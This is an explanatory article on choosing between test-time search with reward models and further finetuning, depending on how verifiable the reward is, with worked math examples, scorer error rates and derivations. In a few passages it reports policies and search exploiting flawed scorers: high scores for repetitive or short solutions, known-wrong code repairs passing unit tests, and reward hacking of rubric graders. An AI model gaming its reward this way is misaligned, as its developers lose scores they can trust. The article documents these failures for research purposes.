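# Test-Time Search or Further Finetuning: How the Verifiability of the Reward Bears on the Choice

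## What are the two ways of using a reward, and what makes a reward verifiable?

A large language model writes an answer one small piece of text at a time, assigning probabilities to the possible next pieces and drawing one of them. The same prompt can therefore produce different answers, some better than others. Developers who want better answers more often usually start from a *reward*, a number that grades an answer, and they can use it in two ways. In *test-time search*, the model writes several candidate answers to each user's prompt, and the user receives only the one with the highest reward. In *finetuning*, developers use rewards before any user sends a prompt, adjusting the model's weights (the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its output) until good answers become more probable.

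Test-time search and further finetuning both take computing power and engineering effort, so a team with a limited budget must decide where to spend it. Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, argue that the decision could follow from whether the reward is verifiable. This idea is hard to make precise because "verifiable" can mean several different things.

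### Two prompts and their rewards

In one problem from MATH, a widely used collection of high-school competition problems, a fraction equals 2/5 and its denominator is 7 less than three times its numerator. The task is to find the numerator, which is 14. A natural reward is 1 for any solution that ends in 14 and 0 for everything else. A solution that makes an algebra mistake and ends in 7 gets 0, even if it is clearly written, while a lucky guess of 14 gets 1.

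Now suppose a user writes that her brother borrowed money two years ago and hasn't mentioned it since. They will both be at a family wedding next month, and she wonders whether to bring it up. Her question has no answer key. Developers can ask people to rate replies, or to say which of two they prefer, and use those judgments as the reward, though sensible raters will sometimes disagree. People can't judge every reply, so in practice developers train a second network to predict their judgments.

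### The vocabulary

The *policy* is the language model viewed as a probability distribution π(y | x) over possible answers y to a prompt x. The *reference model* is the policy before search or further finetuning, and it is the baseline for measuring gains from either method.

A *reward model* is a trained network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score, which stands in for the true reward. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, sort these models by how much text they grade at once. An *outcome reward model* (ORM) grades only the finished answer. A *process reward model* (PRM) grades each step given the steps before it. On the fraction problem, a PRM could give a high score to the line 5x = 2(3x − 7) and a low score to the next line if it read 5x = 6x − 7. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step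 by Step*, trained a PRM on about 800,000 labels from people who marked each step of a solution as positive, negative or neutral. They graded a whole solution by multiplying the PRM's probabilities that each step was correct.

Test-time search does not change the model's weights. The simplest form is *best-of-N*, in which the policy writes N complete answers and the system returns the one with the highest score. *PRM-guided decoding* chooses by score at every step instead of once at the end. Finetuning changes the weights. It can train the policy to imitate example answers, train it on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer, or use reinforcement learning, in which the policy writes answers and training makes the high-reward ones more probable. A finetuned model does not need a scorer to answer users.

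The same reward model can be used for search or finetuning, and Lightman and colleagues add that the resulting system is only as reliable as that model. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) had already compared the two methods on grade-school arithmetic problems.

### What "verifiable" runs together

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons on reinforcement learning for language models, makes the usual distinction between verifiable rewards and learned ones. A verifiable reward comes from a deterministic program that checks, for example, whether an answer matches or the tests pass. A learned reward is a score from a model trained on human preferences or labels. The distinction is useful when building a training run, since a program takes almost no compute per answer and is harder to game than a learned scorer. But it is too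 coarse for choosing between search and training, because it mixes three properties, and a reward can have one of them without the others.

One question is whether anything can check the true target at all. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) describes an ideal ground-truth verifier that returns the correct reward for every answer, but notes that in practice it is often too expensive or technically infeasible. For the fraction problem, such a verifier is easy to build if the target is the right final number. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies of faulty scorers, points out that developers have to choose the target. If they want valid reasoning, then rewarding the lucky guess of 14 is a mistake. No such verifier exists for the question about the brother's debt, and making the scorer deterministic does not provide one. A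 program that counts the words in a reply returns the same number every time, but that number does not measure whether the reply is good.

The scorer a system has in use may be less accurate than the one it had in training. Developers have the correct answers to the training problems, but a user who asks a mathematics question usually doesn't know the answer, so the checker that made the reward verifiable has no answer to compare against. Cobbe and colleagues addressed this with a method that has since become standard. For each training problem, they sampled 100 solutions, labelled each by whether it reached the known answer, and trained a verifier (an ORM, in the terms above) to predict those labels. On each new problem, they sampled 100 solutions and returned the one the verifier ranked highest. They used the correct answers to the test problems only afterwards, to mark the results.

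Search in mathematics therefore usually relies on a learned scorer, as search for good advice does, or on a vote among the candidates. The fraction problem is one exception, because anyone can check the answer by substituting 14 and getting 14/35, which is 2/5. The answer to a problem that asks for the number of ways to seat eight guests can't be checked this way.

Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, give an idea of how much less accurate scoring is without a reference answer. They scored 104,160 responses to recent competition problems with two models, only one of which was given the reference answer. They measured the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a scorer ranks a randomly chosen correct response above a randomly chosen wrong one; guessing gives 0.5. The result was 0.983 with the reference answer and 0.871 without it. The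 two scorers also differed in model and scoring method, so not all of the gap comes from the reference answer. Qwen3.6, the model that scored without the reference answer, reached only 0.744 on responses it had generated itself.

For scorers that return a plain yes or no, two rates describe accuracy: the false-positive rate, or share of wrong answers that the scorer accepts, and the false-negative rate, the share of correct answers that it rejects. Gupta and Joshi combine them as

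J = 1 − (false-positive rate) − (false-negative rate).

J is the difference in average reward between a correct and a wrong answer. It is 1 for a perfect scorer and 0 for one whose verdicts don't depend on whether the answer is correct. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a rule-based checker tested on 500 MATH problems had 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, which makes J about 0.90. It also reports 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives for a language model in the same role, which makes J about 0.50.

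Two scorers with the same J can still make different kinds of errors. Egashira and colleagues call an error *random* if its probability, given the true verdict, does not depend on the prompt or the answer, and *systematic* if it does. A checker that compares strings, and so rejects 0.5 when the key has 1/2, makes the same mistake every time. So does a language model that approves a response consisting of a single colon, a failure that Gupta and Joshi also record. A policy can learn to trigger or avoid systematic errors, which changes the scorer's error rates during training, but it cannot learn to do either with random errors.

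### From proof assistants to preference models

Proof assistants come closest to the ideal. Lean, the best-known one in this literature, checks formal proofs mechanically, and its verdicts are about as certain as anything in computing. But it certifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement, which may not express the intended problem. Gupta and Joshi cite a system that translates ordinary answers into formal language and then proves them. About 15% of the answers it accepted were wrong.

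Unit tests are small programs that run code on chosen inputs and compare the results. Their great advantage is that they can run at the moment of use, as long as someone has written them, but their coverage is thin. On a sample from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software-repair tasks, in 28.5% of cases an attacker program that kept trying found a known-wrong repair that passed the tests. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) stresses that such errors persist on particular tasks rather than occurring at random. Tests can also make the opposite error. Gupta and Joshi report that 61.9% of the tests in one set written by language models were defective and rejected the correct repair.

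Checkers that compare an answer with a reference answer err mostly by rejecting correct answers. On mathematics, at least 99% of the answers that rule-based checkers accept are correct, but on average they accept only 86% to 93% of correct answers, and only 35% to 58% on general science questions. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) describes testing a checker by rewriting the reference answer in a form with exactly the same meaning and seeing whether the checker still accepts it. The result depends a good deal on the checker's settings. In an audit of this kind that Gupta and Joshi cite, four configurations of common checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewrites.

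ORMs and PRMs trained on checked outcomes learn from the answer key and can then score solutions without it, but their scores are only approximate. A solution that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning is labelled as good in the training data, as both Cobbe and colleagues and Lightman and colleagues acknowledge. In a common automatic method for labelling steps, which Shen and colleagues describe, the policy finishes the solution several times from a given step, and the step counts as correct if at least one attempt reaches the known answer. This label shows that the step can lead to the answer, but not that the step is valid. Human labels can also be wrong. Gupta and Joshi put the share of wrong labels in the dataset of Lightman and colleagues at about 20%.

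*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) calls rubric graders "semi-verifiable". Someone writes a list of criteria, with positive weights for good features and negative weights for bad ones, and a language model decides whether the reply meets each criterion. The reward is the sum of the weights of the criteria met, divided by the sum of the positive weights. For the brother's debt, a rubric might give 5 points for suggesting a private talk before the wedding, 3 for offering a way to open it, and −4 for assuming that he is acting in bad faith. A reply that suggests the private talk but assumes bad faith scores (5 − 4)/8, or 0.125. Judging each criterion is easier than judging whether the advice is good, but the choice of criteria is still someone's opinion. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes a grader that misjudges a criterion from a rubric that leaves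 out something important. A better grader fixes only the misjudgements, which are fairly common. On the harder half of a set of disputed criteria, the accuracy of 18 graders, averaged over met and unmet criteria, ranged from 55.65% to 84.81%, where guessing would give 50%.

Preference models are the least verifiable rewards. They learn from pairs of answers to give the preferred one the higher score. As Liu and colleagues note, this training determines only the differences between scores, so a score of 3.2 means nothing by itself. The only way to find the models' errors is to collect more human judgements.

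| Scorer | Can anything check the true target? | Can the scorer run when a user asks? | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof assistant | Yes, once the problem is in formal language | Yes, on the same condition | A formal statement that misses the intended problem |
| Unit tests | As far as the tests reach | Yes, if tests exist for the task | Passing the same wrong programs every time |
| Answer checker with a key | Yes, for the final answer | No | Rejecting correct answers in unexpected notation |
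| ORM or PRM trained on checked outcomes | Yes, for the final answer | Yes | High scores for flawed solutions that look right |
| Rubric grader | Only by judgement, one criterion at a time | Yes, if someone writes a rubric for the prompt | Lenient verdicts; criteria that miss the point |
| Preference model | No | Yes | Hard to know without more human raters |

The rows are ordered from more to less checkable targets, but the column on use does not follow that order. The mathematics answer key, the most familiar verifiable reward, is the only scorer that is unavailable during search.

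### The claim

Shen and colleagues, at the University of California, San Diego, and Databricks, argued at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning that test-time search guided by a process reward model (PRM) delivers the largest gains when rewards are checkable. When rewards are noisier and subjective, they wrote, training on several objectives at once helps more. This training shapes the model's shared representations, the internal features it uses to compute all its answers.

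Their introduction says this "could guide" where effort goes, but the heading over the finding is firmer and drops the "could". When rewards are subjective, they still see search as a refinement on top of training and do not recommend abandoning it.

A good test of the claim would apply both search and finetuning to the same reference model, with comparable compute and under several rewards. The results would support the claim if search's lead over finetuning shrank as the rewards became harder to check. The evidence would be stronger if the task stayed fixed and only the reward varied, because mathematics and personal advice differ in many other ways, including how often the reference model already writes a good answer that search could select.

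Shen and colleagues propose that checkable rewards favour search over further training. It would be evidence against this if search improved helpfulness or honesty much more than training did, or if further training clearly beat search in mathematics. The second result is a serious possibility because reinforcement learning can use the answer key itself, while search has to rely on a learned approximation of it. This suggests that checkable rewards should favour training instead.

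The pattern could also hold for a different reason than the one they give: search may do well wherever the available scorer is accurate. If so, search should also work well for a subjective quality when the scorer is very good, and work badly in mathematics when the PRM is poor. Any such comparison needs a final grader other than the scorer that guided the search, because best-of-N raises its own scorer's marks almost by definition.

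## How does search with a reward model pick an answer?

### Choosing among finished answers

Best-of-N samples its N answers independently and needs one score for each. An ORM gives that score, but a PRM scores every step, so its users need a rule for combining the step scores. Lightman and colleagues multiplied them, while *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) took the lowest. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) found that using the last step's score alone worked best. The rules can give very different scores. For a solution whose steps score 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.95, the product is 0.38, the minimum is 0.5 and the last score is 0.95. Multiplying also penalises length, since the product for ten steps that each score 0.95 is only 0.60.

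A small counting problem illustrates the remaining methods. Five guests sit in a row, and two of them, Ann and Ben, refuse to sit next to each other. In how many orders can the five sit? There are 5! = 120 orders, and Ann and Ben are neighbours in 48 of them, so the answer is 72. A user who doesn't know the answer can't check it by substituting it back into the problem, so the system needs a learned scorer.

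Suppose the policy writes five solutions. Two end in 72, with scores of 0.62 and 0.58. One ends in 96 and scores 0.85, and two end in 90, with 0.30 and 0.25. Best-of-5 returns 96. A simple majority vote ties between 72 and 90. *Score-weighted voting* adds up the scores of all solutions that share a final answer and returns the answer with the largest total:

â = argmaxₐ Σᵢ 1[aᵢ = a] · r(x, yᵢ),

where aᵢ is the final answer of solution yᵢ and r is the scorer. Here 72 wins with 1.20, against 0.85 and 0.55. Readers who compare published numbers should know that some papers, *LATTS* (2025) among them, use the name "best-of-N" for this weighted vote.

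Adding a vote to a reward model's scores doesn't always help. With 256 solutions per problem from a 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 model, Wang and colleagues found that combining voting with their process reward model raised accuracy on MATH from 44.5% to 45.2% but lowered it on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, from 93.2% to 92.4%. They concluded that voting can worsen the results when the reward model is already good enough for the task. Lightman and colleagues saw no noticeable gain from adding a vote. Voting also requires answers that can match, as when two solutions both give 72. Two replies to a question about a brother's debt won't match, so open-ended advice loses this safeguard.

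### Choosing one step at a time

In PRM-guided decoding, the policy writes K candidates for the next step, the PRM scores each, and the system keeps the best one and asks for K continuations of it. With K = 3 and invented scores, the seating problem might go like this:

| Step | Candidate | PRM score | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ignoring the refusal, there are 5! = 120 orders. | 0.82 | Yes |
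| 1 | Count the orders in which Ann and Ben are neighbours. | 0.64 | No |
| 1 | Ann and Ben take 2 of the 5 seats, so there are 10 orders. | 0.11 | No |
| 2 | As neighbours they act as one guest, which gives 4! = 24 orders. | 0.40 | No |
| 2 | As neighbours they act as one guest, and either can sit on the left, which gives 2 × 4! = 48 orders. | 0.88 | Yes |
| 2 | They are neighbours in half of the orders, or 60. | 0.09 | No |
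| 3 | 120 − 48 = 82. | 0.05 | No |
| 3 | 120 − 48 = 72. | 0.96 | Yes |
| 3 | The answer is 48. | 0.12 | No |

The policy could have used its nine steps to write three complete solutions instead, and best-of-3 might then have failed. Suppose two of the solutions leave out the fact that Ann and Ben can swap places and end in 96, while the third includes it but makes a subtraction error and ends in 82. No scorer could then select the correct answer, 72, because none of the solutions reaches it. Best-of-3 gives the policy no second try at the subtraction, whereas guided decoding needs only one good candidate at each step.

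The size of this effect is easy to work out for an idealised case. Let p₁, …, p_H be the probabilities that the policy gets each of H steps right, given that everything before was right. At least one of N complete solutions is correct with probability 1 − (1 − p₁p₂⋯p_H)ᴺ. Guided decoding with a perfect scorer succeeds if each step has at least one good candidate, which happens with probability

∏ₕ [1 − (1 − pₕ)ᴷ].

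For three steps with pₕ = 0.3 and N = K = 4, both methods generate twelve steps. The first probability is about 10% and the second about 44%.

But an imperfect scorer can discard the right path. Suppose one of the first candidates had been an unusual but correct idea, which is to seat the other three guests and then put Ann and Ben in two of the four gaps around them. This gives 3! × 4 × 3 = 72. A second candidate wrongly gives Ann any of the 5 seats and then Ben any of the 3 that aren't next to hers, though Ben has only 2 such seats unless Ann sits at an end. If the PRM gives the gap method 0.48 and the wrong idea 0.74, the system drops the gap method at once, and the surviving path leads to 5 × 3 × 3! = 90. With best-of-N, the policy would have finished both, and a scorer given the finished solutions might have chosen 72. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) points out that the reward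 affects which response every method selects, but in step-level search it also affects what the policy writes.

Published evidence suggests this risk is not small. In *GPRM*, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) tested six earlier PRMs with both guided decoding and best-of-8, using eight candidates and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as the policy. Averaged over six sets of mathematics problems, guided decoding was less accurate than best-of-8 with all six PRMs, by 0.2 to 3.9 percentage points. With five of them, it was also less accurate than a majority vote among eight answers, which needs no scorer.

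### Keeping several paths open

*Beam search* reduces the danger by keeping more than one partial solution. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* describes a version in which the policy writes N first steps, the PRM scores them, and the system keeps the best N/M (four if N = 16 and M = 4). The policy then writes M next steps from each one kept, which brings the number back to N, and the cycle repeats until the solutions end. A score-weighted vote then picks the answer. In the seating problem, keeping even two first steps would have kept the gap method in the search.

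The simpler methods, guided decoding and best-of-N, are special cases of beam search. Guided decoding keeps a single path. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) notes that best-of-N is a beam search one level deep that treats the whole answer as one step.

To score a candidate step, *lookahead search* has the policy continue from it for up to k more steps, always choosing the most probable next token, and uses the PRM's score at the end of that continuation. The extra steps may expose a mistake that was hard to see at first, but they raise the amount of generation from N sampled answers to about N × (k + 1). With k = 0, the method is ordinary beam search.

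*Monte Carlo tree search*, which researchers first developed for the game of Go, can also return to a path it had set aside. It repeats four operations: it selects a promising partial solution, adds new steps to it, plays the solution out to estimate how good it is, and passes the result back to every step on the path. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning*, give the usual rule for selection, which picks the step a that maximises

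Q(s, a) + c √(ln N(s) / N(s, a)).

Q(s, a) is the estimated reward for taking step a after the partial solution s, N(s) is the number of visits to s, N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried a there, and the constant c sets the weight of exploration. The second term is large for steps that the search has rarely tried. Lookahead search omits this exploration, on the grounds that exploration mainly helps to learn values that a trained PRM already estimates.

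*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* compared best-of-N, beam search and lookahead search on 500 MATH problems, with a version of Google's PaLM 2 as the policy and at most 256 sampled answers per problem. Beam search clearly beat best-of-N with few samples but often did worse than best-of-N with many. Lookahead search generally did worst for the same compute. The paper's explanation is that stronger search finds more of the PRM's mistakes, such as high scores for repetitive or very short solutions.

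The results also depended on problem difficulty, which was divided into five levels by how often the policy solved a problem unaided. Beam search did better than best-of-N on the third and fourth levels, but got worse with more samples on the two easiest. No method made much progress on the hardest level. Choosing the method by difficulty took 16 samples to reach about the same accuracy as best-of-N with 64.

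Beam search with a PRM is still used. *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026) reports that with it, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model matches the 32-billion version on three mathematics sets. Newer methods divide the compute less evenly. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) predicts how high the rewards from each partial answer could go and samples most from the most promising ones. It obtains higher rewards than best-of-N for the same compute, but these are the reward model's own scores and don't establish that the answers are better.

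### Where step labels come from

A PRM has to learn to score unfinished solutions, which an answer key doesn't cover, so Lightman and colleagues had human labellers check 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems and stop at the first incorrect step in each. The team preferred to show them solutions that the current PRM rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, since each of these had to contain a mistake the PRM had missed. In a smaller simulated version of the process, choosing solutions this way made each label about as useful as 2.6 labels from randomly chosen solutions.

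With the resulting PRM, best-of-N solved 78.2% of 500 held-out MATH problems, and the PRM's lead over an ORM widened as N grew. The comparison wasn't quite fair, because the two scorers had trained on different solutions. The team therefore trained small reward models on identical solutions and used the large PRM to label either each step or the whole solution. The models trained on step labels selected better solutions at every dataset size. This is good evidence that knowing where a mistake occurs helps, apart from any difference in label quality.

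Such labels are expensive, especially for harder mathematics. Annotating *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test of step-level checking on frontier problems, took over 500 hours of work, mostly by people with advanced degrees. The paper found that solutions usually begin correctly and go wrong after a few steps, so step-level search has a correct beginning to build on.

Wang and colleagues replaced the annotators by automatically sampling several completions from each step. Their *hard* label is 1 if any completion reaches the known answer and 0 if none does, while their *soft* label is the fraction that do. Suppose the second step of the seating problem is "4! = 24", and one of eight completions corrects the omission and reaches 72. The hard label is 1 and the soft label is 0.125. If the second step is instead "2 × 4! = 48" and seven of eight completions reach 72, the hard label is still 1 but the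 soft label is 0.875.

The team checked the method against 160 GSM8K steps they had labelled by hand. With four completions per step, 86% of the hard labels were right. More completions made the hard labels less accurate, because a bad step had more chances to reach the right answer by luck. The soft labels kept getting closer to the human ones. But PRMs trained on either kind of label performed about equally well, and the team used hard labels for convenience.

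On MATH, these automatic labels produced a better PRM than Lightman and colleagues' human labels. Wang and colleagues had four times as much data, but they also point out that the human labels were for solutions written by GPT-4, while their own policies were open models that wrote differently. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* reports the same problem with PaLM 2, where even best-of-N easily exploited a PRM trained on the human labels. A PRM that works well for one policy may therefore work poorly for another.

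### Correctness, value and advantage

Replacing annotators with sampled completions also changes the score from a judgment of whether a step is correct to an estimate of how likely the solution is to succeed from that point. In reinforcement learning, this likelihood is called a *value*. Q^π(s, a) denotes the probability that policy π reaches the right answer after partial solution s and next step a.

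A step can be incorrect and still have a high value, meaning a good chance of leading to the right answer, as one of Wang and colleagues' examples shows. An arithmetic sequence starts at 18, and its first six terms have the same sum as its first seven. The problem asks for the thirteenth term, which is −18. An outcome reward model (ORM) ranked a wrong solution first, by 0.84 to 0.73. The process reward model (PRM) gave only 0.53 to that solution's incorrect line for the six-term sum, 90 + 15d, and ranked a solution ending in −18 first. But the winning solution also gets the six-term sum wrong, giving 108 + 30d instead of 108 + 15d, and the PRM scored that line 0.85. That score is wrong as a judgment of correctness but reasonable as an estimate of value, since the solution did reach the right answer.

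Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue that value isn't the best guide for search either, because it mixes the merit of a step with the merit of everything before it. They propose scoring the change. If V^π(s) is the chance of success before the step, the *advantage* of the step is

A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s).

In their example, a beam holds two partial solutions. The best next step from the first lowers its chance of success by 0.05, and one from the second raises its chance by 0.20. Suppose the first falls from 0.60 to 0.55 and the second rises from 0.20 to 0.40. Ranking by value puts the first step ahead, and if other steps from the first solution also score above 0.40, the second solution drops out of the beam even though it was improving. Correctness, value and advantage also differ for a step that restates the question. The step is correct, it leaves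 the solution's value unchanged, and its advantage is zero.

Ranking by advantage alone would ignore how promising a path already is, so they use the score Q^π(s, a) + α A^μ(s, a), where α is a weight and μ is a second policy, the *prover*. The advantage term measures progress as the change in the prover's chance of success. A weak prover fails from almost everywhere and a very strong one succeeds from almost everywhere, so in both cases few steps change that chance.

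Their preferred prover is the original policy given several attempts. If the policy succeeds with probability q, at least one of K attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᴷ. If a step raises q from 0.1 to 0.3, this probability rises by 0.20 with one attempt, about 0.42 with four, and only about 0.03 with 32, so the step stands out more clearly with four attempts than with one or 32. Consistent with this, a best-of-4 prover worked better in the experiments than best-of-2 or best-of-32. For their largest policy, which has 27 billion parameters, a 9-billion-parameter model was a better prover than the policy itself.

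Setlur and colleagues tested the idea on MATH with three sizes of Google's Gemma 2, using the answer key as the final grader. They report that beam search with the new scorer was more than 8% more accurate than best-of-N with an ORM and needed 1.5 to 5 times less compute, though their detailed results put the saving at 10 times for the two smaller models. Some of the accuracy gain doesn't depend on searching step by step. For the 9-billion-parameter model, using the new scorer only to rank finished solutions gained about 4% over the ORM. Beam search with the new scorer also needed about 8 times less compute than beam search by value alone, which is more direct evidence that advantages help.

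The same scores also improved reinforcement learning. Using them as rewards gave over 6% higher accuracy than using an ORM and required five to six times fewer samples. So having better step scores isn't by itself a reason to choose search over finetuning.

### Scorers that reason before they judge

Most PRMs produce a score in a single pass. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GenPRM*, trained one that writes an analysis of the step, then writes and runs a short program to check it, and reads the output. The score is the probability it then gives to the word "Yes". For the seating problem, such a program could list all 120 orders and count those in which Ann and Ben are neighbours.

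The training labels also use a form of progress. The team divides the chance of success after a step by the chance before it and counts the step as good if the ratio is at least 0.8. Raising the threshold to 1, which rules out any step that lowers the chance of success, gave worse results.

On ProcessBench, where a scorer must find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none, the 7-billion-parameter GenPRM reached an F1 score of 75.2, a measure that balances accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on sound ones. Averaging eight separate analyses of each step raised this to 80.5, above the 78.3 of a conventional PRM ten times its size. A version trained on the same data without the written analysis scored 60.0. Most of the difference comes from the analysis in words, since writing and running code added just 1.2 points with the full model and eight analyses. GenPRM needs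 more computation because it must generate text at every step for every candidate, several times over if it averages, and Zhao and colleagues list this as a limitation.

GPRM, the scorer that Zhang and colleagues built, scores each step using the steps that follow it as well as its own verdicts on the earlier steps. An odd-looking detour can therefore earn a good score if later reasoning uses it. This takes little extra computation in best-of-N, where every answer is already complete, but guided decoding has to finish each candidate before GPRM can score it.

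The team ran the 4-billion-parameter version with and without the later steps to measure the gain in accuracy and the added computation. In best-of-8, including the later steps raised average accuracy from 47.8% to 50.0% and used 15.9% more tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads or writes). In guided decoding with eight candidates, it raised accuracy from 48.6% to 55.0% and used 71.7% more tokens and 42.4% more time. GPRM was the only scorer in their comparison with which guided decoding beat best-of-8. But nearly three quarters of that lead comes from one competition set, AMC23, and on MATH guided decoding was still behind, at 80.0% against 82.6%. At judging steps, the 4-billion GPRM only equals the 7-billion GenPRM in Zhang and colleagues' table, where both score 74.3 on ProcessBench. Its larger contribution to search therefore probably comes from the later steps, which show how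 each candidate turns out, much as in lookahead search.

### Steps in proofs and in advice

Every step-level method requires an answer that can be divided into steps. Mathematical derivations come close to having natural steps, because each line makes a claim that either follows from earlier lines or doesn't, and a reader can often judge it before seeing the next. Researchers still have to choose how to separate the steps. Lightman and colleagues finetuned their policy to put each step on its own line, while Zhao and colleagues found that line breaks divided the answer too finely and had their policy write numbered steps instead.

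The reply about the brother's debt has no such natural divisions. One could split it into sentences or paragraphs, but a sentence like "I'd leave it until after the wedding" is neither valid nor invalid. It may be wise if the reply goes on to suggest a quiet call the week after, and evasive if it stops there. *PRO-Step* (2026), which trains a PRM for answering questions with the help of document searches, gives some idea of how agreement on labels falls when steps are harder to judge. Its research team labelled 50 sequences of steps by hand and compared their labels with those of the language model that had labelled the training data. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.82 for steps that gave an answer, 0.52 for searches and 0.12 for intermediate reasoning, where the labeller had to decide whether a passage added "new useful information".

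A step's value may be measurable even when nobody can say whether the step is right. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that PRMs for software agents already estimate the value of an action from eventual outcomes. For advice, one could sample several endings to a half-written reply, score the finished replies with a preference model and average the scores. Shen and colleagues likewise guide decoding by how engaging an explanation is, as well as by its accuracy. But a program can compare a mathematical answer with a key, while this method scores advice with another model, so the step score for advice inherits that model's errors and adds sampling noise.

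The designer also has to choose how long each step is. According to *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), shorter steps allow more flexible guidance but multiply the branches and the computation, while longer steps make the feedback less precise. A short piece of advice may have no natural division into steps, in which case the whole reply is one step and guided decoding is the same as best-of-N.

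## What does finetuning change that selection cannot?

Search can return only text that the policy happens to write. If one sampled answer is good with probability p, then N independent samples include at least one good answer with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

Even with a perfect scorer, best-of-N returns a good answer with probability at most 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is the probability that the reference model gives to good answers, usually called *coverage*. With N = 16, this limit is about 56% for p = 0.05 but only about 1.6% for p = 0.001. Reaching 56% with p = 0.001 would take about 820 samples.

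As the seating problem showed, step-level search overcomes low coverage when the difficulty is spread over several steps, but it helps much less when the difficulty is concentrated in one. If one step needs an idea that the policy produces once in a thousand attempts and the rest are routine, guided decoding with 16 candidates per step still succeeds only about 1.6% of the time.

Search also leaves p unchanged, so the system starts again from 0.001 when the next user brings a similar problem. Finetuning can raise p, and because it changes the weights, the improvement can carry over to prompts outside the training data.

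### Imitation and reinforcement learning

In *supervised finetuning*, developers collect example answers and adjust the weights to minimise

−Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where yₜ is the t-th token of an example. This makes each example more probable, no matter who wrote it. A worked solution to the seating problem could therefore teach a method that the policy would almost never have tried. But someone has to supply the solution, and the loss treats all examples as equally good.

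Reinforcement learning uses answers that the policy writes itself. The usual objective is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the average reward, and the second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over answers sampled from the policy, and β sets the penalty per unit of divergence. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

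For years, the standard algorithm was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which typically trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. *Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), now common for mathematics, omits that network. The policy generates a group of answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight solutions to the seating problem end in 72, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct solution gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training raises the probability of answers with positive advantages and lowers that of the others.

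If all eight solutions are wrong, every advantage is zero and the group provides no learning signal for the problem. For p = 0.001, this happens in about 99% of groups. So low coverage hampers reinforcement learning as well as search. The only remedy within reinforcement learning is to train on easier problems, which may raise p on the hard one.

### One target for both methods

The KL-penalised objective has an exact solution, and a short derivation gives it. For a fixed prompt x, the policy should maximise the average of r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)). Dividing by −β turns this into minimising the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) − r(x, y)/β. Now define

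π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Written in terms of π*, the quantity to minimise is KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). Z(x) doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore π* itself.

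With a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, this solution multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β). For β = 0.2, the factor is about 148, which would raise the probability of a correct answer from 5% to 89%, or from 0.1% to 13%. An answer with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero.

Search can approximate π* for one prompt at a time. If a system samples many answers from the reference model and picks one with probability proportional to exp(r/β), the distribution of its choices approaches π* as the number of samples grows. Best-of-N instead always picks the answer with the top score, and a larger N acts roughly like a smaller β. With a perfect scorer, best-of-N would need about 140 samples to raise a success rate from 0.1% to 13%, and it would need that many again for every such prompt. Finetuning is done once and stores an approximation of π*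 in the weights, though that approximation may be poor, especially on prompts unlike those in the training data.

Even an exact copy of π* doesn't always favour the better answer. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Aware Decoding*, make the point with two answers, y₁ and y₂:

log(π*(y₁ | x) / π*(y₂ | x)) = log(π_ref(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x)) + (r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))/β.

Suppose the reference model gives vague advice about the brother's debt 20 times as often as specific advice, and the specific advice earns 1 more point of reward. With β = 0.5, π* still gives the vague advice 2.7 times as often. Unlike KL-penalised training, best-of-N would return the specific advice whenever one of the N samples contained it and the scorer ranked that sample first.

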